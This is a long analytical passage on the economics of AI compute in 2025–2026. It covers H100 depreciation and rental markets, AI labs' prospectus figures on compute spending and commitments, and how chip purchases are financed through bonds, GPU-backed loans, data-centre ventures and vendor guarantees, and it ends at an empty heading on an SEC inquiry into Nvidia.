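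Burry's claim has done badly on that test so far. SemiAnalysis found that customers were renewing H100 contracts in early 2026 at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. Some of those renewals run through 2028, when the oldest H100s will be more than five years old. The midpoint of the one-year price fell only 21% between the first half of 2023 and April 2026. It would have fallen more than 60% if rents had dropped at the same rate as Cottier and colleagues assumed chips lose value, 28% a year.

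Failure rates don't support a three-year life either. Meta's Llama 3 training run was unexpectedly interrupted at a rate of about once a year for every six GPUs. Even if every interruption had destroyed a chip, which is far too pessimistic, about 60% of the chips would still work after three years and 35% after six. But nobody yet knows how H100s will hold up in their fifth and sixth years of heavy use. Resale prices are weaker evidence, because dealers list asking prices for small lots, and an owner selling 50,000 chips at once would probably get much less.

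However, the H100 has held its value well in large part because of the chip shortage, which may ease. JPMorgan's forecast implies that 43% more AI chips will ship in 2027 than in 2026, and Anthropic's decision to give up its H200s may be an early sign that large customers will give up older chips when they can get better ones.

Depreciating chips over six years can misstate profits even if every chip lasts that long. Companies usually charge the same depreciation every year, which makes sense if a chip earns about the same every year. If rents instead fell by 28% a year, the owner would collect 73% of the six years' rent in the first three years but record only half the chip's cost. Profits would look too high in those years and too low later.

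The other problem is limited electricity. One megawatt can run about 670 H100s, which would bring in $16 million a year at $2.74 an hour each. The same megawatt of GB300s would bring in $42 million at $10 an hour each. An owner who can't get more power has a good reason to scrap H100s that still make money, but only if they can buy the new chips and rent them out at close to $10 an hour.

### What a rental price measures

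A rental price is what one more chip-hour is worth to the last customer willing to pay for it, so it rises quickly when chips are short. It is also the right figure for a lab to use when deciding whether to rent chips for an extra experiment, or whether to rent out its spare ones.

The short-term rental price is a poor guide to what the leading labs pay, because most of their capacity is on long private contracts. A lab with a five-year contract at $2.30 an hour per chip pays that rate whether short-term rents are $5 or $15. Multiplying its chip count by the current short-term rent could overstate its spending several times over.

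Because the short-term market is small, it is also sensitive to small changes in the labs' plans. Suppose 90% of all capacity is on long contracts and 10% is available for short hire. If the holders of the long contracts rent out 2% of their chips, the short-term supply grows by 18%, and it shrinks by the same amount if they need 2% more. Labs took up short-term supply in this way in early 2026, when they renewed old H100 contracts and rented extra capacity for shorter terms, leaving almost nothing for everyone else.

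## What the AI companies' accounts show about compute spending

Because the leading labs' rental contracts are private, their accounts are the best guide to what they pay. A company that offers shares to the public has to publish a prospectus with audited annual accounts. Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), published theirs before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. SpaceX followed in May and Anthropic in October. OpenAI's listing was not due until 2027, and most of its figures come from press reports.

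Accounts rarely separate final runs from other compute, so researchers have to estimate the cost of those runs themselves.

### Final runs and the rest of research

Epoch AI compared OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024 with the cost of its final training runs. It took the total from press reports, then estimated the cloud cost of the final run for each model OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025. These dates fall three months later than the calendar year to allow for the time between paying for a run and releasing the model. OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so its cloud bills covered nearly all of its compute.

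OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, basic research, unreleased models and generating training data.

OpenAI's $5 billion total is uncertain. Press reports gave $3 billion for training models and a separate $1 billion for "research compute amortization", and Epoch AI notes that it isn't clear what the second item covers. If OpenAI spreads the cost of research compute over two years, a $1 billion charge means it spent $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. If the $1 billion is the year's spending, the total is $4 billion, and final runs took 12% of it.

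In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise for the two Chinese labs, using the R&D compute costs in the labs' prospectuses. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
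| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu think the model's final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments for those models. Zhipu's R&D figure covers only what it paid outside suppliers, so including its own machines would reduce its share.

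These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

In theory, a lab that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what worked. MiniMax fits this theory. Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, to train its own models. Zhipu doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether the theory holds.

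The shares suggest that older cost models allowed too little for research. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute of a final run by 1.2 to 4 to include experiments. Dividing spending on R&D compute by the cost of final runs gives about 4 for MiniMax, 8 for Zhipu and 10 for OpenAI. Part of the difference is research that will also benefit later models.

### OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI's 2025 financial statements, as reported in the press, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 compute budget of about $17 billion, which is half of OpenAI's costs that year and about $1.30 for every dollar of revenue.

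If OpenAI split that money evenly between R&D and inference, as Epoch AI estimates, it spent about $8.5 billion on each. This is close to the $9 billion that OpenAI had been projected to spend on R&D compute.

Revenue has since grown about as fast as the compute budget. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $13 billion in August 2025 and more than $40 billion in August 2026.

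### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's accounts are much more detailed. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the American form of prospectus, on 26 October and added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the first-half compute total below, and Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) gives the third-quarter bill. The quarterly split within each half-year is calculated from ratios that Parekh reports.

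| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $2.51 |
| April to June 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $1.77 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.71 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $0.58 |

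Anthropic's revenue grew nearly fifteenfold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while its compute costs grew fourfold. It made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, its first in the period covered by the filing.

Anthropic then lost $567 million in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which "costs significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments". Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion without a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

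Half of the quarter's compute bill therefore went on short-term capacity, which was scarce that year. Anthropic didn't publish how much more it paid for this capacity than it would have under long contracts. If it paid twice as much, committing earlier would have saved it $2.5 billion and reduced its compute spending from 58 to 43 cents per dollar of revenue.

The third-quarter figures are unaudited. The much larger first-half net loss of $80.7 billion has little to do with compute. About $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar instruments, which give investors a right to shares. Those rights became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

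### Research and serving customers

Spending on training and inference is harder to separate. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving paying customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, and that computing and infrastructure for R&D cost $9.7 billion. The R&D figure can't be right, because Anthropic's total compute bill for those months was $8.945 billion. It may be the whole R&D budget, including salaries.

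If the $2.4 billion is right and consists entirely of compute, serving customers accounted for 27% of the compute bill. The other 73%, or about $6.5 billion, would cover R&D and any other uses, such as free accounts. R&D's share would then be much larger than in OpenAI's even split in 2025, but the two labs may classify free users differently.

Anthropic has published figures showing that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July, and that research AI systems carried out themselves took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure gives the share for final training runs. If Anthropic spent a tenth of its R&D compute on them, as OpenAI did in 2024, they would have cost up to $650 million in the first half of 2026. That share may be wrong for a lab that was growing this fast.

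### Why the totals range from $517 billion to $901 billion

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it has spent so far. Published totals for these commitments rose by almost three-quarters in about ten weeks, partly because the company signed more contracts and partly because journalists counted different things.

The minimum in Google's cloud contract rose from about $111 billion in the draft prospectus that leaked around 20 October to $114.5 billion in the public filing six days later and $121.3 billion on 2 November.

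The second effect explains most of the disagreement over the October filing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds $417 billion of contracts to $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Forlini describes the $417 billion as a deal signed on 31 December 2025, but the Google, Amazon and SpaceX contracts all date from 2026, so it is more likely the total of contracts signed after that date. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of lease payments separately and doesn't include them in the total.

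Kahn counted $475 billion of cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion including leases. The $275 billion difference matches the $125 billion of lease payments plus the upper figure of $150 billion for later capacity. Parekh's total of about $800 billion includes $161 billion for leasing Google's chips through Broadcom. These may be the same leases with interest included, since Forlini's figure excludes interest.

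| Date in 2026 | Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | $517 billion | Compute deals known to The Information | Parekh |
| 21 October | Up to $750 billion | Draft prospectus, including up to $150 billion still in negotiation | Parekh |
| 26 October | $542 billion to $567 billion | Contracts and later capacity, without the separate leases | Forlini |
| 26 October | Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases, leases and later capacity | Kahn |
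| 28 October | About $800 billion | The same, with leases at a higher value | Parekh |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed in October | Rijo |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same, updated | EconoTimes |

The last figure, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), is the best one to use because Anthropic calculated it and it is the most recent. It is a total over almost two decades, so comparing it with one year's revenue is misleading.

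### How much is take-or-pay

A take-or-pay contract obliges the customer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. The named contracts differ greatly in this respect.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same; Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
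| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel for a breach, or cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029 | Either side could end the original contract at 90 days' notice |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | | |
| Broadcom (Google's chips) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | |

The first three contracts contain explicit minimums, which add up to $276.2 billion. That is the part of the total that is clearly take-or-pay.

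The binding part is probably much larger. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in arrangements that Anthropic can terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met. The other $682 billion, or 76%, is neither terminable nor subject to such conditions, though Anthropic might still avoid paying some of it if a supplier fails to deliver.

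The contracts in the table add up to about $644 billion, which leaves roughly $250 billion of the 2 November total unexplained. Sean notes that the filing's table of obligations leaves out the extra Google capacity for 2028 to 2031. If the 2 November total leaves it out too, Anthropic's planned spending is well over $900 billion.

### SpaceX as buyer and landlord

xAI's spending is difficult to separate from that of its owner, SpaceX, which rents out much of its capacity. According to the investment site inter.capital, SpaceX's May prospectus disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for access to both Colossus sites. That comes to $45 billion over three years, nearly as much as Epoch AI's $47 billion estimate of what Colossus 2 cost to build. Further deals had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion by October.

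SpaceX spent roughly $27 billion on the 946 megawatts in place at Colossus 2 by June 2026, almost all of it on computing equipment. This estimate uses Epoch AI's standard rate for servers and networks and the construction cost that SpaceX deleted from the draft prospectus.

Little of that is the cost of training Grok. Renting out chips has also changed SpaceX's results. Parekh reports that the company's AI business drove its first profit as a public company, announced in October. But the rental income depends on tenants' plans, and Anthropic has already given up a cluster of about 50,000 H200s.

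### Growing revenue against fixed costs

Investors draw opposite conclusions from Anthropic's accounts. Optimists think revenue has overtaken compute costs and further growth will pay for the contracts. In September 2026, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, by the company's measure of revenue retention. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

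The pessimistic reading starts from the gap between what Anthropic owes its suppliers and what its customers have committed to spend. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June, while Anthropic owes its suppliers $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 alone. The company has been offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which would narrow the gap but reduce its margin somewhat.

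Anthropic could also lose its revenue faster than most companies could. Azhar (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of that revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Anthropic therefore can't save money by pausing research and relying on its existing models, at least while rivals keep improving theirs.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 to 47% between the second and third. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and other products is close to saturation. Mowshowitz instead attributes the slowdown to disappointing models and stronger competition from OpenAI, and expects growth to recover. Saturation would be much worse for Anthropic, because a better model wouldn't restore growth.

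### What revenue the commitments require

Under the 10 November amendment, $451.6 billion of the commitments are due before the end of 2030. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the first year, which leaves about $381 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or an average of $117 billion a year.

Costs other than compute took 43% of revenue in the second quarter and 33% in the third, excluding the donation charge. Suppose they take 40% from now on, so that 60 cents of every dollar can go to compute. To break even, Anthropic would need annual revenue of:

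- in the year to September 2027: $70.7 billion / 0.6 ≈ $118 billion
- from then until the end of 2030: $117 billion / 0.6 ≈ $195 billion, on average

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Growth of about 45% a year would bring it to the second figure, and revenue grew slightly more than that in the third quarter alone. At that pace, the company would fall almost $20 billion short in the first year, but it could easily cover the gap with the $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments it held in September.

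If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, it would have $41 billion a year for compute. Its reserves would cover the shortfall until about the beginning of 2029. If it dropped every contract that it can terminate or whose conditions remain unmet, the reserves would last until early 2030, assuming those contracts are spread evenly over time. Both estimates exclude new fundraising. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposed to sell 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

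The calculation may understate Anthropic's compute spending because it assumes that existing contracts supply all the compute the company will need. Mowshowitz expects the company to need more. A further fall in token prices could also push compute above 60 cents of each dollar.

Anthropic could rent out capacity it doesn't need, but that would help little in a general slump, because other labs would also have spare chips and rents would be low just when Anthropic needed the money.

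At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei said that a lab that orders too little compute loses customers to competitors, while one that orders too much may be unable to pay. He said that Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. That caution proved expensive in the third quarter of 2026, when the company had to buy half its compute at short-term prices. Anthropic has since committed to so much more compute that too little demand is now the greater risk.

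## Financing contracts: how investors' money reaches the chip makers

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay for far more computing than their current revenue could cover. Their suppliers have to buy the chips first and collect rent over the following years, so somebody has to finance the chips until the rent comes in. That money reaches Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom by six main routes.

| Route | Example | Amount | Who loses first if demand fails |
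|---|---|---|---|
| A hyperscaler's own cash | Alphabet's outstanding orders, June 2026 | $811 billion | Alphabet's shareholders |
| Share sales by labs | Anthropic's stock-market listing, November 2026 | $56 billion to $63 billion proposed | Anthropic's shareholders |
| Corporate bonds | Meta's bond sale, October 2025 | $30 billion | Meta's shareholders, then the bondholders |
| Loans secured on GPUs | CoreWeave's loan, May 2024 | $7.5 billion | CoreWeave's shareholders, then the lenders |
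| Separate data-centre companies | Meta's Hyperion site, October 2025 | $27 billion | Meta, through a guarantee, and Blue Owl's investors |
| Vendor financing | Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus, August 2026 | Up to $105 billion | Nvidia |

### Cash from older businesses

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. They plan to spend $740 billion in 2026, or 80% more. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of $828 billion with SpaceX included.

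| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Negative |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | Negative |
| SpaceX | Up to $88 billion | Negative |

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets. Alphabet and Meta still report large profits because their accounts spread the cost of a chip over five or six years, even though they pay for it upfront. But a company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Microsoft also has little room, since its operations generated almost $183 billion in its latest financial year, not much more than it plans to spend in 2026.

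Alphabet has placed the largest orders. A Wall Street Journal analysis, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts Alphabet's purchase commitments at $811 billion at the end of June, mainly for technical infrastructure. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the total including leases had passed $1 trillion by October, nearly eight times the level of a year earlier. Alphabet doesn't publish how much of this is for chips. It would still have to pay if demand for AI failed, and its advertising profits would cover at least part of the bill.

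### Shares and bonds

When a lab sells shares, the money usually passes through a cloud company before it reaches a chip maker. The lab pays the cloud company rent, which the company uses to buy chips or repay the money it borrowed to buy them. Shareholders have no right to repayment, so shares are the safest kind of finance for a lab whose revenue is hard to predict. Anthropic's shares began trading around 18 November 2026. Tangermann (2026) reports in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* that the Nasdaq index fell by more than 4.5% two days later.

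Bonds suit companies with steady profits from other businesses. Meta sold $30 billion of them in October 2025, some of which it doesn't have to repay for 40 years, longer than any AI chip will last. The buyers are relying on Meta's advertising business for repayment and would lose money only if Meta as a whole could not pay.

Oracle's bonds carry more of the risk of AI itself. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion. Oracle has to build the data centres and fill them with chips before OpenAI owes the money. It sold $18 billion of bonds that month, and in February 2026 it said it would raise another $45 billion to $50 billion during the year, about half of it from shares and similar instruments.

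If OpenAI can't pay, Oracle will still owe its lenders, landlords and suppliers. Soon after the contract became public, the rating agency Moody's warned that Oracle was relying on a small number of AI companies. Oracle was the first of the big technology companies to report negative free cash flow because of AI data centres. In October 2026 it told investors it expected to return to positive free cash flow in 2028. According to the Chinese news site ifeng.com, Oracle plans to reduce its upfront costs through vendor financing and customer prepayments, which would move some of the risk to the chip makers and to OpenAI.

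### Loans secured on GPUs

CoreWeave had no large older business to borrow against, so it borrowed against its chips and its customers' contracts. It raised $2.3 billion in this way in 2023, $7.5 billion in May 2024 and $2.6 billion in July 2025. The arrangement works roughly like this:

1. A customer signs a take-or-pay contract for several years of computing.
2. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary to hold the contract and the chips.
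3. Lenders advance most of the purchase price as the chips arrive.
4. The customer's payments go first to running costs and the loan, and CoreWeave gets what is left.
5. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take the chips.

If a GPU costs $50,000 installed and three-quarters of the price is borrowed at an illustrative 9% over five years, repayments come to about $9,300 a year. If the customer failed and CoreWeave had to rent the chip out on the open market for 80% of the time, it would need $1.33 an hour to cover the repayments. At the October 2025 low of $1.70 an hour for an H100, that would leave $0.37 for electricity, staff and the building. If rents fell more than about 22% below that low, they would not cover even the loan.

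The lenders' main protection is therefore the customer's ability to pay. CoreWeave took out the July 2025 loan to buy equipment for OpenAI, so those lenders depend on OpenAI almost as much as Oracle's do. Even so, the interest rate was much lower than on earlier loans, at 4 percentage points above the benchmark compared with about 9.6 points on the 2023 loan. The early loans had worked out well, but demand for chips was strong throughout that period, so no one learned what a used cluster is worth in a slump.

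### Companies set up to own data centres

Meta paid for Hyperion, its huge site in Louisiana, through a separate company. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of this company and Meta kept 20%. The company was to spend $27 billion, raised mostly through bonds, on buildings, power and cooling. Meta will rent the site and pay the company enough to service the debt.

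Meta initially agreed to rent for only four years, starting in 2029, with options to extend to 20. Investors would not normally lend for two decades against a four-year lease, so Meta also guaranteed to compensate the bondholders for losses if it leaves before the 20 years are up. The rating agency S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own debt.

Meta therefore bears most of the risk of an empty data centre, although little of that risk appears among its debts. 凤凰网 reports that Meta considers a payment under the guarantee unlikely and so records no liability for it. Accounting rules also keep the lease off the balance sheet until the rent starts. Meta puts its initial lease commitment at about $12.3 billion. In June 2026, it had $347 billion of leases across all its sites that had not yet begun.

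Meta pays for the chips itself, and none of the $27 billion goes toward them. The venture leaves Meta more cash to buy chips, so chip makers benefit from this kind of finance even though they are not part of the contract.

### Nvidia's support for OpenAI

In vendor financing, a supplier helps a customer pay for the supplier's products. Nvidia's plans to help OpenAI in this way have changed three times since September 2025.

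The first plan was a non-binding letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia's shares rose on the news. More than two months later, Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, acknowledged that the companies had still not signed a final agreement (Fortune, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*, 2025).

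Nvidia and OpenAI never signed the $100 billion version of their investment deal. Instead, Nvidia bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Amazon and SoftBank invested in the same round.

Nvidia then offered guarantees. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, is developing a 10-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in Ohio that would cost more than $500 billion, including chips. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders wanted a financially stronger company to back the project. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion of the financing, and Nvidia's shares fell 5%. By mid-August the proposed guarantee had fallen below $120 billion (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*).

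Nvidia signed later that month. Jon Peddie Research quotes Kress as saying that the guarantees cover land, power and the building shells for about 4.25 gigawatts, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years and fill almost exclusively with Nvidia's equipment. Fortune (2026) puts Nvidia's maximum exposure from all its guarantees at $108.5 billion, of which $3.5 billion is for smaller cloud companies, leaving $105 billion for Ohio.

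The guarantee shrank because it covers less of the campus. The amount per gigawatt barely changed, from $25 billion in the July proposal to $24.7 billion in the signed version. Nvidia can decide later whether to support the rest of the campus.

The $105 billion is a maximum, and Nvidia would probably lose less in a default because someone else might rent the buildings. But OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak. Nvidia's chip sales would then be falling too, and another tenant would be hard to find. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, and it makes the guarantee more dangerous to Nvidia than it would be to a company in another industry.

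Nvidia supports its customers in other ways too. It rents back some of the chips it sells to the neocloud IREN. It has also signed 15-year leases on data centres that it expects to hand over to other companies, and it is working with Apollo, BlackRock, KKR and other investment firms to raise more than $500 billion of outside money. Shilov puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in November 2026. Subtracting the $390 billion promised to suppliers leaves about $150 billion for customers.

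### AMD's warrants and Broadcom's financing

AMD gave OpenAI a different incentive. When OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to take six gigawatts of AMD's chips, it received warrants, which give it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price passes a series of targets, the last of which is $600.

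At $600, the shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt. That is about half Morgan Stanley's estimate for a gigawatt of Nvidia's GB300s. In effect, AMD is offering a discount paid in shares, at the expense of its other shareholders, who will own less of the company. AMD risks much less than Nvidia if demand fails, since OpenAI earns no shares for chips it doesn't install. The first gigawatt was due from the second half of 2026, so most of the warrants still depend on future purchases.

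Anthropic's newest contracts combine leasing with supplier finance. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing. It began signing these agreements around the end of September 2026, and its rent over the five-year leases totals $125.2 billion before interest. Forlini lists Broadcom as its largest infrastructure partner, with $42 billion of potential financing, followed by Google with $20 billion and Amazon with $15 billion, though Anthropic may not use all of the money. Broadcom helps make the Google chips that Anthropic leases, so it would be helping a customer pay for its own product.

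Some of the risk falls on much smaller firms. According to Parekh, the draft prospectus warned that some of the operators had limited histories. One builder, Cipher, agreed to pay the first $359 million of any cost overruns at a Texas site for Fluidstack, a partner of Anthropic.

### The charge that the money is circular

Critics think these deals make demand look stronger than it is. Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that suppliers were funding almost all of the customers and that real demand from end users was tiny. If Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI rents computing capacity from Oracle, and Oracle buys chips from Nvidia, Nvidia reports revenue that its own money helped fund. Investors may then treat that revenue as evidence of demand and bid up the shares of all three companies.

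An invented case shows what happens to the money. A supplier buys $10 billion of shares in a lab:

1. The lab spends the $10 billion on cloud computing.
2. The cloud company spends $3.5 billion on buildings, power, staff and other firms' equipment, and $6.5 billion on the supplier's chips.
3. The supplier reports $6.5 billion of revenue. At a 75% gross margin, the chips cost it about $1.6 billion to make, so its gross profit is about $4.9 billion.

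The supplier has paid $10 billion for shares in the lab and got $4.9 billion back after production costs, so it has $5.1 billion less cash, before tax. If the lab goes bankrupt, the supplier loses that $5.1 billion. It will still have reported $4.9 billion of gross profit on the sale, and the loss on the shares will appear separately, perhaps years later.

Whether the sale was a good one depends on what the shares are worth. If they are worth $10 billion, the supplier made an ordinary investment and sale. If they are worth only $7 billion, it gave the lab a hidden discount of $3 billion, and the true price of the chips was $3.5 billion instead of $6.5 billion. Outsiders can't easily tell which is the case, because the latest price of a private lab's shares comes from a funding round in which its suppliers took part.

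If other investors would have supplied the same $10 billion, the supplier's investment created no extra sales.

The money that Nvidia invests in AI labs and gets back as chip sales has been small compared with its total sales. Fortune reports that Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs. If 65% of that came back as chip sales, Nvidia would receive about $32 billion. Even if the labs spent all of it in the year to January 2027, it would be less than 8% of Nvidia's expected revenue for that year.

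Nvidia's guarantees could matter more, because the chip sales they support might not happen without its credit. Dina reports that a separate agreement to finance OpenAI's chip purchases could reach $350 billion for the whole Ohio campus. The 4.25 gigawatts that Nvidia has guaranteed would account for about $149 billion of that, spread over several years.

Nvidia's customer base has also shifted towards companies that are more likely to need help with financing. Estrada (2026), in Fortune's *CFO Daily* newsletter, presents this shift as a strong answer to people who think AI is a bubble, because it shows that demand is broad. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), data-centre sales to customers other than hyperscalers reached $47.5 billion in the October quarter, up 195% in a year. Based on the reported growth rates, sales to hyperscalers grew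 by about 71%, and the other customers' share of data-centre revenue rose from 31% to 44%. These other customers include manufacturers and other ordinary businesses that pay with their own money, but also neoclouds that rely on borrowed money and rent mainly to labs and hyperscalers. The figures don't separate the two groups, so they are weak evidence for or against a bubble.

### How much customers now pay

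The strongest argument against the charge of circular financing is that customers outside the circle are paying a larger share of the compute bill. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic's revenue covered only 63% of its compute bill in 2025, so investors had to pay the rest. By the first half of 2026, revenue from customers could cover the whole compute bill and some other costs.

OpenAI is further behind, since its compute budget for 2026 is still larger than its annualised revenue.

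Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also part of the circular financing, since they have invested in Anthropic, supply its computing and pay for its models. About a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from two customers. Parekh notes that Microsoft and Meta have cut their spending on Claude, which at least suggests that they were not buying it merely to support Anthropic's revenue.

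The labs also pay far less now than their suppliers are investing. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter is equivalent to $39 billion a year. Adding OpenAI's budget of about $50 billion gives about $90 billion, or roughly an eighth of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to invest in 2026. Part of the gap arises because the labs pay rent over several years and the hyperscalers also build for themselves and for other customers. The rest is a bet that AI revenue will keep growing fast. Customers' payments are largely enough to rebut the charge against Anthropic's present spending, but there is no such evidence yet for capacity that opens in 2028.

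### The telecoms comparison

The usual precedent is the telecoms boom that ended in 2000. Makers of network equipment lent money to young telephone and internet companies, which spent it on the lenders' equipment. Lucent, the largest American maker, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. One of those customers, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001. As others failed or stopped buying, Lucent lost the loans and the sales, and its revenue fell by more than half in two years.

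In a November 2025 memo to analysts, Nvidia rejected the comparison with Lucent and said that it did not rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue. That position became harder to defend in 2026. Nvidia's investments in labs and the maximum value of its guarantees now total about $158 billion, or 37% of expected annual revenue, a larger share than Lucent's.

But Nvidia can afford much bigger losses than Lucent could. Its operating profit in the October quarter was $77.5 billion, so two quarters of profit would almost cover the whole amount, whereas Lucent's promises came to several years of profit. Nvidia also paid shareholders $28.1 billion that quarter in dividends and share buybacks, which it could stop in an emergency.

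Customers are also using the equipment. AI chips were almost fully rented for most of 2026, whereas most of the optical fibre laid in the 1990s was carrying no traffic when that boom ended. The unsold servers of November were the first real sign of spare capacity. One company that installs Nvidia's systems told Martin that demand was "nonstop" even without financial help. A wave of Lucent-style failures would be unlikely to bankrupt Nvidia, but it could severely cut the company's sales and would hurt neoclouds and their lenders far more.

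### Warnings from public institutions

The International Monetary Fund's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the AI boom with the dot-com bubble in October 2025. He thought a crash would be less likely to cause a financial crisis because technology companies were funding the boom mainly with their own cash instead of debt. He expected that shareholders would lose money but banks would be largely safe.

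That reason is weaker now that four of the five biggest spenders have negative free cash flow. The Bank of England anticipated this change in its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, citing industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. It warned that a fall in the value of AI companies could therefore also cause losses for lenders.

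The two assessments are largely compatible, because the IMF described how companies had paid for past spending, while the Bank considered how they would pay for more. Events in 2026 have moved in the direction the Bank expected. Neither institution predicted a crash, and both wrote before the labs' revenue rose sharply.

### The SEC inquiry into Nvidia

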